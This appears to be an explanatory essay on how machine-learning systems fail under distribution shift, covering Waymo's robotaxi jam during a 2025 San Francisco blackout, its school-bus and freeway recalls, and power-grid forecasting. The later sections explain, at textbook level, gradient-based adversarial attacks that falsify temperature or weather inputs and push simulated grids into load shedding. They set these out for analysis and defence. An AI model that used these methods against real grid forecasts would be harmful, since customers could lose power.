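That Saturday, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where American rules require every driver to stop and the first to arrive goes first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But at some signals, a car requests confirmation from a remote agent that it may go, and it stands still until it gets an answer.

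Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars sent many more requests for confirmation than usual. Answers slowed down, and some cars remained stopped at intersections. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

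Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that outside experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. Waymo's explanation, a backlog of requests, fits the events better, because cars without a connection could not have sent a surge of requests. Some cars may also have lost contact.

The commission counts a "stoppage event" when a car is stopped for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the area, about two per car, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The company says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After a city hearing in March 2026, San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

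The hearing also revealed facts that are not in Waymo's filing. At least three cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City officials complained that Waymo was slow to respond, taking almost an hour in one case. Waymo apologised for the disruption but would not say at the hearing how many remote operators it has for its fleet.

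### Familiar signals in an unfamiliar city

Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals, and its cars handled them thousands of times that day. Distribution shift can involve strange inputs, such as a road sign covered in snow, but it can also happen when every input is familiar, through changes in how often inputs occur or which ones occur together.

Suppose a car passes 60 signals an hour and requests confirmation at 15% of the dark ones. If one signal in a thousand is dark, the car makes about one request every 110 hours of driving. If every signal is dark, it makes nine an hour, a thousand times as many, even though its behavior at each dark signal is the same.

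A blackout also gives every car in the area the same reason to request help in the same hour. On an ordinary day, the cars' requests have little to do with one another, so when one car has difficulty, the rest usually don't. Developers could test one car at any number of dark signals without discovering the problem with simultaneous requests, because an agent would be free to answer in each test.

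Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued that the event was foreseeable. "This is not an edge case", she told Axios, because California loses power all the time. Waymo replies in effect that its confirmation policy had worked during smaller outages. Both can be right, since power cuts are common but very few have hit hundreds of robotaxis, partly because fleets of that size are new. Driving data will therefore contain almost no examples to learn from. But engineers don't need examples to ask what would happen if every car requested help at once. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, called the blackout a preview of an earthquake and proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials.

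### Eight hundred cars and ten agents

The example below shows how quickly a human fallback can fail. Its numbers are invented because Waymo has not disclosed its staffing.

A company has 800 cars on the road. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request per hour, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer it. That makes 800 × 30 = 24,000 seconds of work, or about 6.7 agent-hours, every hour. The company employs ten agents to handle moments when several requests arrive together. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and varying call lengths, gives an average wait of less than two seconds.

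A blackout adds the nine requests an hour from the earlier example, so each car sends ten. The cars would need 67 agents, but the ten on duty can answer only 1,200 requests an hour. A car waiting for an answer sends no new requests, so the queue levels off when the cars still driving send as many requests as the agents can answer. This happens when 1,200 / 10 = 120 cars are driving and the other 680 are stopped in the road.

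| Invented example with ten agents | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per car per hour of driving | 1 | 10 |
| Agents needed to keep up | 7 | 67 |
| Average time a car stands still per request | about 32 seconds | 34 minutes |
| Cars standing still at any moment | 7 | 680 |

If the surge starts all at once, roughly 120 + 680e^(−10t) of the 800 cars are still driving after t hours. After six minutes, 430 cars have stopped, and after 15 minutes, 624 have.

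Doubling the number of agents to 20 would keep only 240 cars moving instead of 120. Preventing the jam would take 67 agents, who would have almost nothing to do on other days. Ten agents also have little spare capacity on ordinary days. They can serve 800 cars that each send up to 1.5 questions an hour, or 1,200 cars that each send one. A company that adds cars faster than agents can use up this spare capacity even without a blackout, and on most days nobody would notice until it was nearly gone.

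Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may therefore release a car that is still blocked by another. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning such requests elsewhere in the industry, and warns that they can cause delays beyond those caused by a shortage of agents.

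Waymo made two changes. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests about dark signals. An internal alert also goes off when such requests suddenly increase, so that staff can step in sooner. By the arithmetic above, reducing requests is much more effective than the alert. But it also removes a second opinion that Waymo had introduced "out of an abundance of caution". The added risk depends on how often agents used to tell a car not to go, and Waymo did not give that figure in either of its accounts of the outage.

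### Copies of one driver

If two components each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together only 0.01% of the time. Two copies of one model that receive the same input fail together 1% of the time, so the second copy adds no protection. Cars in a fleet fall between these extremes because no two see exactly the same scene. But if a shared weakness causes even a tenth of each component's failures, the two fail together about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often as if their failures were independent.

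Freeway construction zones provide a clear case of such a common-cause failure. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that on 18 May 2026, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction. A month earlier, five cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp closure signs on a single day. Independent drivers who each made such a mistake at one closure in a hundred would make about seven mistakes in 700 closures, whereas seven cars running the same software can all make it at the first closure they meet.

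The same uniformity makes repairs quick. After the events in May, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, and every car capable of driverless operation had new software within two weeks of the first update. No one could retrain a city's human drivers that quickly. But if an update introduces a fault, it spreads through the fleet just as fast.

During the blackout, the cars all followed the same rule for when to request help and relied on the same group of human agents. Stopping at a dark intersection to wait for advice is a reasonable precaution for one car, but many cars doing it at once block the road. Smith warns that the resulting gridlock may be difficult to clear if a company treats each vehicle as independent rather than as part of a broader system. Evidence that individual cars are safe is therefore not enough to show that the fleet is safe, and regulators need to examine how all the cars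 behave together when communications fail, agents are overwhelmed or roads close.

Smith also applies this argument to the industry's definitions of automation levels. Engineers class Waymo's system as Level 4, which means it must handle its own failures and stop safely without a driver's help within its operating domain. If a car waiting for remote assistance pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs in Level 3, the class for systems that still need a person to take over. He wants the engineering standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop.

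In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Cummings and Koopman propose requiring further permits once a fleet exceeds a certain size, to show that its operator can cope with large-scale failures. This seems right, since the invented example shows that a fallback can be adequate for one fleet and inadequate for a larger one with identical cars. The blackout would have jammed San Francisco even without Waymo's cars. Police officers had to direct traffic by hand, and the city's rail services cut back. But cars that had stopped to wait for advice still held up the ambulance and the firefighters.

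### School buses before and after the repair

Drivers in Texas, as in most of the United States, must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing, and stay stopped until it has finished. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school-bus failures to a software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. An existing feature made the cars get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved on. The fault came from the combination of the new predictor and the existing feature, which had not changed.

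The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault. In December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

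By then, the Austin school district had counted 19 passings. Five of them came after Waymo had assured the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of these five may have involved cars that had not yet been updated, because the update did not reach the last cars until 17 November. But the count had risen to 23 by late January, Education Week (2026) reports.

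*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, documents one of the later cases in unusual detail. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. Its software prompted a remote agent in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nothing in the report suggests that the agents were overloaded. Five other vehicles, all with human drivers, also passed the bus.

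On 6 November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to determine whether an earlier recall had fixed their school bus safety violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified took place after Waymo finished installing the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is not public, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

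The repair may still have reduced the rate of incidents, even if most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the repair and the opening of the query. If there had been 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next twelve, for example, most would have come after the repair, although the monthly rate had dropped from 10 to 2.5. The regulator has not yet reached a finding. But incidents continued after the repair, so it did not make the cars stop reliably for school buses.

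### Why a repair is hard to verify

Retraining a model can change answers it used to get right. In the school-bus case, the new predictions also caused an unchanged part of the program to make the car behave differently. A later release that improves the predictions again could bring the fault back or create a similar one elsewhere.

The same visible failure can also have several causes. Waymo corrected the car's tendency to prioritize getting out of the way over staying put. In January, the car stayed put until an agent gave it wrong information. Replaying the September incidents would have been a sensible test of the corrected software, but the software could have passed without the test revealing the January problem.

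Showing that a car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters with school buses takes about 30,000 encounters without a mistake, by the arithmetic for failure-free testing. Strictly speaking, the count starts again with each new software release. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out its correction and began installing it six days later. That speed is reasonable when children are at risk, but it leaves no time for 30,000 encounters on real roads. Simulation can supply many more encounters, though only with the buses, streets and drivers its designers thought to include.

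Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms, which is largely why robotaxi failures there are so well documented. In a city without such cameras, a robotaxi could pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, and only its operator would have a record of it. A fall in reports may therefore mean that the cars have improved or that fewer cameras are recording them.

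Several of the repairs also change the balance between two reasonable aims, such as clearing the way for buses and staying stopped for children. On freeways, according to Waymo, cars entered construction zones partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The June remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Changing a priority affects behaviour wherever the two aims conflict, including in situations that were not involved in the original failure.

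The freeway remedy soon failed. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June 2026, but on 5 November three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing repeated entries into construction zones despite corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 19 November the company filed another recall for closed freeway lanes, with the remedy still in development. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) notes that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

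A second recall on the same day concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Together, the two recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In May, the company had recalled its software because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Each of these situations is rare, but there are so many kinds of rare situation that a large fleet encounters some of them every week.

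### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo's crash record is nevertheless good. In a peer-reviewed article in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, including Waymo researchers, compared its driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most of eleven groups of crash types, and single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly. An earlier comparison by Kusano and colleagues, over 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

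These comparisons are hard to make fairly because people often don't report minor crashes, while robotaxi companies must report theirs, and robotaxis drive on different roads from the average car. The researchers corrected for under-reporting and for the types of road and vehicle, but these corrections involve judgement. Insurance claims, which come from a different source, support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among human drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment.

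The peer-reviewed comparison still has limits. It covers 56.7 million miles, only a third of the 170.7 million that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by December 2025, and includes no data from 2026. That is too few miles to compare death rates reliably, because American drivers have only a little over one fatality per 100 million miles. Crashes are also fewer but still happen. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but still struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

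These results are consistent with the bad events, partly because crash rates do not count them. The passings in Waymo's school-bus recall and the reported freeway incursions caused no collisions. If a car blocks an ambulance and it arrives 40 minutes late, the delay does not appear in the car's crash statistics. An average also mostly reflects ordinary driving, because that is what happens most often. A car can therefore prevent many injuries by driving much better than a person at intersections and still handle a closed lane worse than a person would.

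The average also doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all together. For example, two cities with 1,000 robotaxis each could both average one stuck car a day. In the first, every car has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of getting stuck on any given day. In the second, no cars get stuck on 999 days out of 1,000, and all of them get stuck on the remaining day. The first city will almost never have more than five stuck cars at once, and a single tow truck could probably deal with them. The second will have 1,000 stuck cars about once every three years, quite possibly on a day when fire engines are also out on calls.

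## Forecasts that schedule the power grid

A grid operator can't suspend service the way Waymo could when too many of its robotaxis got stuck, because electricity is hard to store in bulk and supply has to match demand at every moment. Many power stations need hours to start, so operators decide a day ahead which stations will run, based on forecasts of electricity demand and of wind and solar output. Machine-learning models produce many of these forecasts. A bad forecast can leave a grid without enough stations running the next day, even though the models don't control any equipment directly.

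### From forecast to power station

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) describes a typical planning process. A day ahead, a program solves the unit commitment problem, which is to find the cheapest set of power stations whose combined output matches forecast demand in every hour. Each station has a minimum and a maximum output, a limit on how fast its output can change, and a minimum time it must stay on or off. On the day itself, a second calculation, called economic dispatch, sets the output of the running stations to meet actual demand. If they can't meet it, the operator has to disconnect some customers, which is called load shedding.

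The output of wind and solar farms depends on the weather, so controllable stations have to supply the net load, which is demand minus that output. An error in a wind forecast therefore has the same effect on the plan as an error in a demand forecast.

Because no forecast is exact, operators also hold a reserve of spare generating capacity available at short notice. A simple rule is to hold a fixed share of forecast demand, such as the 3% in the simulations by Chen and colleagues. A better rule adjusts the reserve to how uncertain the forecast is. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues, 2023) reports that reserves in Great Britain are meant to be sufficient in all but four hours a year, or 99.95% of the time.

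If the demand forecast is too high, unneeded power stations run, which wastes money and fuel. If it is too low by more than the reserve, some customers may lose power.

In much of Europe, a daily auction sets electricity prices for the following day. Traders forecast these prices, and so do factories that can shift production to cheaper hours.

### The lockdowns of 2020

Electricity demand forecasts failed in many countries in the spring of 2020 without any attack. Governments closed businesses and told people to stay at home, so electricity use fell and its daily pattern changed. The models had learned from years in which demand was similar from one Tuesday in March to another.

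In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) measured how much the lockdown reduced forecast accuracy and tried to restore it. They worked at EDF, France's main electricity supplier, and started from the kind of model EDF relied on, which adds up separate curves for effects such as temperature, time of year and the previous day's demand. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019. The table gives this model's average error as a percentage of demand, along with the errors of several alternatives.

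| Model | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Continuously updated | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Continuously updated, and told when the lockdown began | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Original model, corrected with Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Original model, every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
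| Weighted mixture of all models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The updated models use a Kalman filter, which compares each new observation with the forecast and adjusts the model by an amount that depends on how fast conditions are expected to change. This improved the forecasts, and adding a person's knowledge of the lockdown improved them further. Setting the filter to allow for the possibility that everything had changed on 16 March cut its error from 3.66% to 2.73%.

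The Italian correction used the fact that Italy had locked down a week earlier. On the first two days, when the filter had hardly any French lockdown data to learn from, the correction reduced the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and the correction became worse than no correction. The Saturday model was poor on its own but useful in the mixture, because its forecasts were too low while the others' were too high. All these figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, since the models received actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

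Grid operators elsewhere had similar trouble. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) reports that California's published forecasts were too high by 1.28% in April 2019 and by 5.39% in April 2020, after staff had adjusted them by hand for a month. In northern Italy, the grid operator's average error was roughly four times its normal level, according to *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021). Germany's case is less clear because its forecasts went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high, a smaller error in the opposite direction.

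These errors did not amount to a crisis. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) found that forecast errors in American electricity markets stayed "within a tolerable range", and in one comparison the forecast was better in July 2020 than in July 2019. Operators were also lucky that demand fell, because this left them with too many power stations ready instead of too few. An equally sudden rise of 5% would have exceeded a 3% reserve.

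### Stating how wrong a forecast may be

An operator can hold more reserve when a forecast is uncertain, provided the stated uncertainty is right. A demand forecast is calibrated if actual demand exceeds the stated 95% level about 5% of the time, and likewise for other levels. The British target of 99.95%, which allows about four hours of insufficient reserve a year, is hard to check in this way. If the reserve were really insufficient for eight hours a year on average, and those hours occurred independently, there would still be about a one-in-ten chance of seeing four or fewer in a given year.

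Conformal prediction is a popular method for turning any forecast into a range with guaranteed coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the range. Suppose a company tests a trained model on 99 days that were not used in training and sorts the sizes of the daily errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, it takes the 90th smallest, say 800 megawatts, and gives every later forecast as plus or minus 800 megawatts. In general, with n test days and a permitted miss rate of α, it takes the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

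To prove this, we rank tomorrow's error together with the 99 past ones. If every order of the 100 errors is equally probable, tomorrow's is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than 800 megawatts. The model can be of any kind and any quality, since a bad one gets a wider range. The only assumption is that the order of the data doesn't matter, which statisticians call exchangeability.

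Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is only an average, so it can hide poor results under particular conditions, such as on the coldest days. Very high coverage also requires a lot of data. For the British level of 99.95%, the rule needs at least 1,999 past errors, and with exactly that many it picks the largest. A company that keeps a separate model for each hour of the day, as the French forecasters did, collects one error a day per model, so it would need about five and a half years of data. In that time, people buy electric cars and heat pumps, so the early errors no longer resemble the late ones.

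A lockdown abruptly violates exchangeability. If the errors behind the French model's 1.39% average followed a bell curve centred on zero, a 90% range would be about ±2.9%. The computer would still display "90%" for this range after the average error rose to 4.83%. But the range would contain the actual demand only 13% of the time if the rise came entirely from a steady overestimate, or 36% if the errors grew equally in both directions.

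Real forecasts have failed in much the same way. *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods of forecasting price ranges on data from 2020 and 2021. Before September 2021, two of the five reached their target coverage. Then electricity and gas prices rose steeply and became more erratic, and none did. Adding ordinary conformal prediction, with regularly refreshed data, did not restore the target coverage in either period. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) reports that a slower drift in Australian data also caused some shortfall, but that versions giving more weight to recent data came close to the intended 90%.

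Another remedy is to adjust the range after every hit or miss. Adaptive conformal inference, which Dutot and colleagues also tested, replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working value αₜ and updates it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ),

where mₜ is 1 if the range missed at step t and 0 if it did not. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which widens the next range, and each hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss. After three misses in a row, the rate falls from 0.1 to −0.035, and the method gives a range of infinite width. This is honest but of no use for deciding how many power stations to start.

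The method's guarantee holds for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not. After T steps, coverage is within 2/(γT) of the target. With γ = 0.05, a year of daily forecasts is therefore guaranteed only to have coverage within 11 percentage points of the 90% target. The guarantee also applies only to the average over the whole period, so needlessly wide ranges in spring can offset a run of misses in a cold week. Dutot and colleagues got their best results by running the method at several speeds on several models and weighting the results by recent performance, and they recommend this combination for practical use.

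An alarm for unfamiliar data would help only if it showed how much less reliable the forecasts had become. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the pandemic. Coverage fell by less than one percentage point in some tasks and by more than 70 in others. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but their readings were barely related to the size of the fall (a correlation of at most 0.19).

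### Inputs chosen to mislead

In a lockdown, the inputs change independently of the model, but an attacker can search for the change that harms the model most. The attacker uses the same mathematics as training, but keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the inputs to increase the loss.

Let x be the list of inputs, δ the list of changes to them, and J a measure of the damage, such as the squared forecast error. The attacker wants to

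maximise J(x + δ), with every |δᵢ| at most ε.

The limit ε keeps the changes small enough to escape notice. A quick way to find a good δ is to calculate the gradient of J, which shows for each input whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the damage. The attacker then moves every input by the full allowance in the harmful direction:

δᵢ = ε × sign(∂J/∂xᵢ).

This is the gradient-sign step. Attackers usually do better by taking several smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time and reducing any change larger than ε to ε.

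A linear model shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose a forecast is a weighted sum of 120 inputs, for example five quantities for each of 24 hours. Each weight has size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and all quantities are measured in standard deviations, a standard unit of how much they normally vary. The attacker moves every input by 0.1. If each change has the same sign as its weight, all 120 contributions add up, and the forecast shifts by

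120 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.6.

If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is

√120 × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.055.

Changes chosen by an attacker have eleven times the effect of random changes of the same size. The ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows as models take in more inputs. Tests with random noise are therefore a poor guide to attacks, and the chance that 120 random signs all match those of the weights is about one in 10³⁶.

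A neural network is not linear, but over small distances it often behaves almost as if it were, and the gradient supplies the weights.

### False temperatures and false storms

In 2019, Chen, Tan and Zhang showed that such attacks could work on demand forecasts even without access to the model's internals. They trained three neural networks on Swiss data from 2015 to 2017 and altered only the temperature forecasts, which utilities often get from an outside service. In one attack, they trained a substitute model on the same historical data, calculated the gradient on the substitute and used the resulting temperatures on the real model. In the other, they repeatedly queried the real model with slightly different temperatures and estimated the gradient from its outputs.

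Temperature changes of at most 4°F (2.2°C) raised the average error from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%. A change of 1°F shifted some hourly forecasts by more than 500 megawatts.

The researchers then fed the false forecasts into a simulated grid with seven generators and a 3% reserve. When the attacker lowered the forecasts, too few generators were running, and the operator had to shed load on 19 of 70 days when the attack used the substitute model and on 22 when it used queries. On most days, the running generators also could not change their output fast enough. Raising the forecasts mainly increased costs.

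The simulated grid was much simpler than a real one. It had no transmission lines and no operator who might have questioned a forecast that demand would fall 10% in a day. The substitute model was also trained on the same data as its target, and the attack may work less well if their training data differ. Even so, at a demand of 8,000 megawatts, a 10% forecast error is 800 megawatts, far more than the 240 megawatts that a 3% reserve provides.

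An attacker could also alter the weather observations that forecasts start from. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google forecasting model that had outperformed the best traditional system. Wind, solar and demand forecasters need the kind of information GenCast produces, though GenCast itself doesn't schedule power stations. Its input describes the global atmosphere in more than five million values, and about nine-tenths of the underlying data comes from satellites.

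GenCast draws random numbers and refines each forecast over 40 rounds, so calculating an exact gradient would take too much computing. Imgrund and colleagues approximated it with two rounds per forecast step and repeated the attack step 50 times. For 100 random cities, they tried to make the model predict extreme weather two days ahead. On average, adding about 0.08% to the normal noise in the data was enough for extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. Their abstract describes this as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but in the experiments the percentage is the strength of the added noise. Adding 0.25% let them raise the forecast wind speed by an average of 111 kilometres per hour, as in a hurricane.

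The attack could also hide real events. In reconstructions of past weather, it removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from the forecast for 2020 and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. It also erased the European heat wave of 2006, but it lowered the forecast around the North Sea to between 5 and 10 degrees Celsius, which a forecaster would surely have questioned in summer. A more careful attacker could have aimed for an ordinary summer temperature.

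### A factory that follows the price

A large forecast error does not necessarily lead to an equally bad decision. The clearest evidence comes from *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026), which examines how much a factory using demand response would lose if someone tampered with its price forecasts. Demand response means shifting electricity use to times when power is cheap or plentiful, which also helps the grid absorb wind and solar power.

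The forecaster is a neural network with 374,000 parameters, trained on German day-ahead market prices from 2023 and 2024, with November 2024 held back for testing. It takes the previous day's prices and the published forecasts of demand, solar power, and onshore and offshore wind. It predicts 24 hourly prices, since the market did not switch to quarter-hour intervals until October 2025. A second program uses these prices to plan the factory's production for the day at the lowest cost. The factory normally draws 1 megawatt but can drop to 0.5 megawatts or rise to a maximum of 1.05 to 1.5 megawatts, depending on how much spare capacity it has. It can store three hours of production. Each day it must make the same total amount, and it must start and finish with its store half full.

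Without an attack, shifting production saved 3.2% of electricity costs in the least flexible version of the factory and 8.3% in the most flexible.

Kortmann and Cramer gave the attacker full knowledge of the forecaster and tested two attacks. The untargeted attack pushed the forecast as far as possible from its original value. The mirror attack was meant to flip the day's price curve around its average, so that expensive hours would look cheap. Both used ten gradient-sign steps. They also removed changes that would have revealed the attack, such as solar power at night.

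They judged that changes of up to 0.1 standard deviations could pass unnoticed. When changes stayed within this limit, the factory kept about 90% of its savings, however flexible it was. The mirror attack could wipe out the savings, but only with changes of around 0.5 standard deviations, which are easy to see in a graph of the data. They repeated the mirror attack on models of four real industrial processes.

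| Process | Savings in November 2024, no attack | Lost to changes of 0.1 | Lost to changes of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

All four kept 93% to 96% of their savings with the smaller changes, but with the larger ones the aluminium plant would have done better running steadily regardless of prices.

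The untargeted attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large as the mirror attack's, but it did less economic harm. Even at 0.5 standard deviations, it left the factory with more than 70% of its savings.

For example, suppose a factory must use 2 megawatt-hours over two hours, with between 0.5 and 1.5 in each hour. The true prices are €40 per megawatt-hour in the first hour and €60 in the second, so using 1 megawatt-hour in each hour costs €100.

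| Forecast prices | Error in each hour | Planned use (MWh) | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 and €60 (correct) | €0 | 1.5 and 0.5 | €90 |
| €90 and €110 | €50 | 1.5 and 0.5 | €90 |
| €49 and €51 | €9 | 1.5 and 0.5 | €90 |
| €51 and €49 | €11 | 0.5 and 1.5 | €110 |

A forecast error of €50 has no effect here because the first hour still looks cheaper, while an error of €11 reverses the order of the prices and turns a saving of €10 into a loss of €10.

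The same holds for 24 hours. The planning problem is a linear program, meaning that the cost and the limits are linear in the hourly amounts pₜ. The limits define the set of allowed schedules, which forms a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. The cheapest schedule always lies at a corner, or at several if there is a tie. False prices change only the direction in which cost falls. The polytope keeps its shape because the machines and the storage tank stay the same. As long as the direction changes little, the same corner remains the cheapest and the plan doesn't change.

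Raising every price by the same amount c doesn't change the direction in any way that matters, because the factory's total use E is fixed:

Σ(Pₜ + c)pₜ = ΣPₜpₜ + cE.

The extra term is the same for every schedule, so it does not change their ranking. Much of the untargeted attack's effect was to move the whole price curve up or down, which produces a large but nearly harmless error. The mirror attack changed the order of the hours by price. In summer, when solar power makes midday prices very low, this order was hard to reverse, and the factory kept some of its savings even under the largest changes. In winter, the savings fell to around zero.

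The result is reassuring for factories, but it doesn't apply to the grid operator's own forecasts. An operator deciding how many power stations to start needs above all to know the level of demand. If a demand forecast is 10% too low in every hour, the grid will be short of power even though the order of the hours is correct. This kind of error is the most dangerous for the operator, but the factory is protected from it because its decision depends on the order of the hours.

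The 90% figure has two other limits. The threshold of 0.1 standard deviations is based on how altered data look to a person, and Kortmann and Cramer did not test an automatic detector, which might be more or less sensitive. They also counted only each plant's own costs. If many large plants used the same forecaster, a false price curve could move all their consumption into the same hours, a common-cause failure that would not show up in one plant's electricity bill.

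### What defences achieve

Adversarial training is the most common defence. Each training step alters the inputs to increase the model's error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on those altered inputs. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) proposes this method for demand forecasts. In *QSTAformer* (2025), Li, Ma and colleagues use it for a model that predicts whether a grid's voltage will recover after a disturbance.

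It has a price. Kortmann and Cramer cite studies of solar and wind power forecasts in which adversarial training made the models more robust but less accurate. In the linear example, one can see why. If the ordinary error has size |e|, the worst error an attacker can cause is

|e| + ε(|w₁| + … + |w₁₂₀|),

and the second term is the 0.6 calculated earlier. Training on attacked inputs lowers this sum, partly by shrinking the weights. Halving every weight would cut the attacker's effect to 0.3, but the model would then respond only half as strongly to a real cold front. For a grid operator, this means accepting a somewhat worse forecast every day in return for protection against an attack that may never come. For a model as large as GenCast, Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training to be too expensive or to cost too much accuracy.

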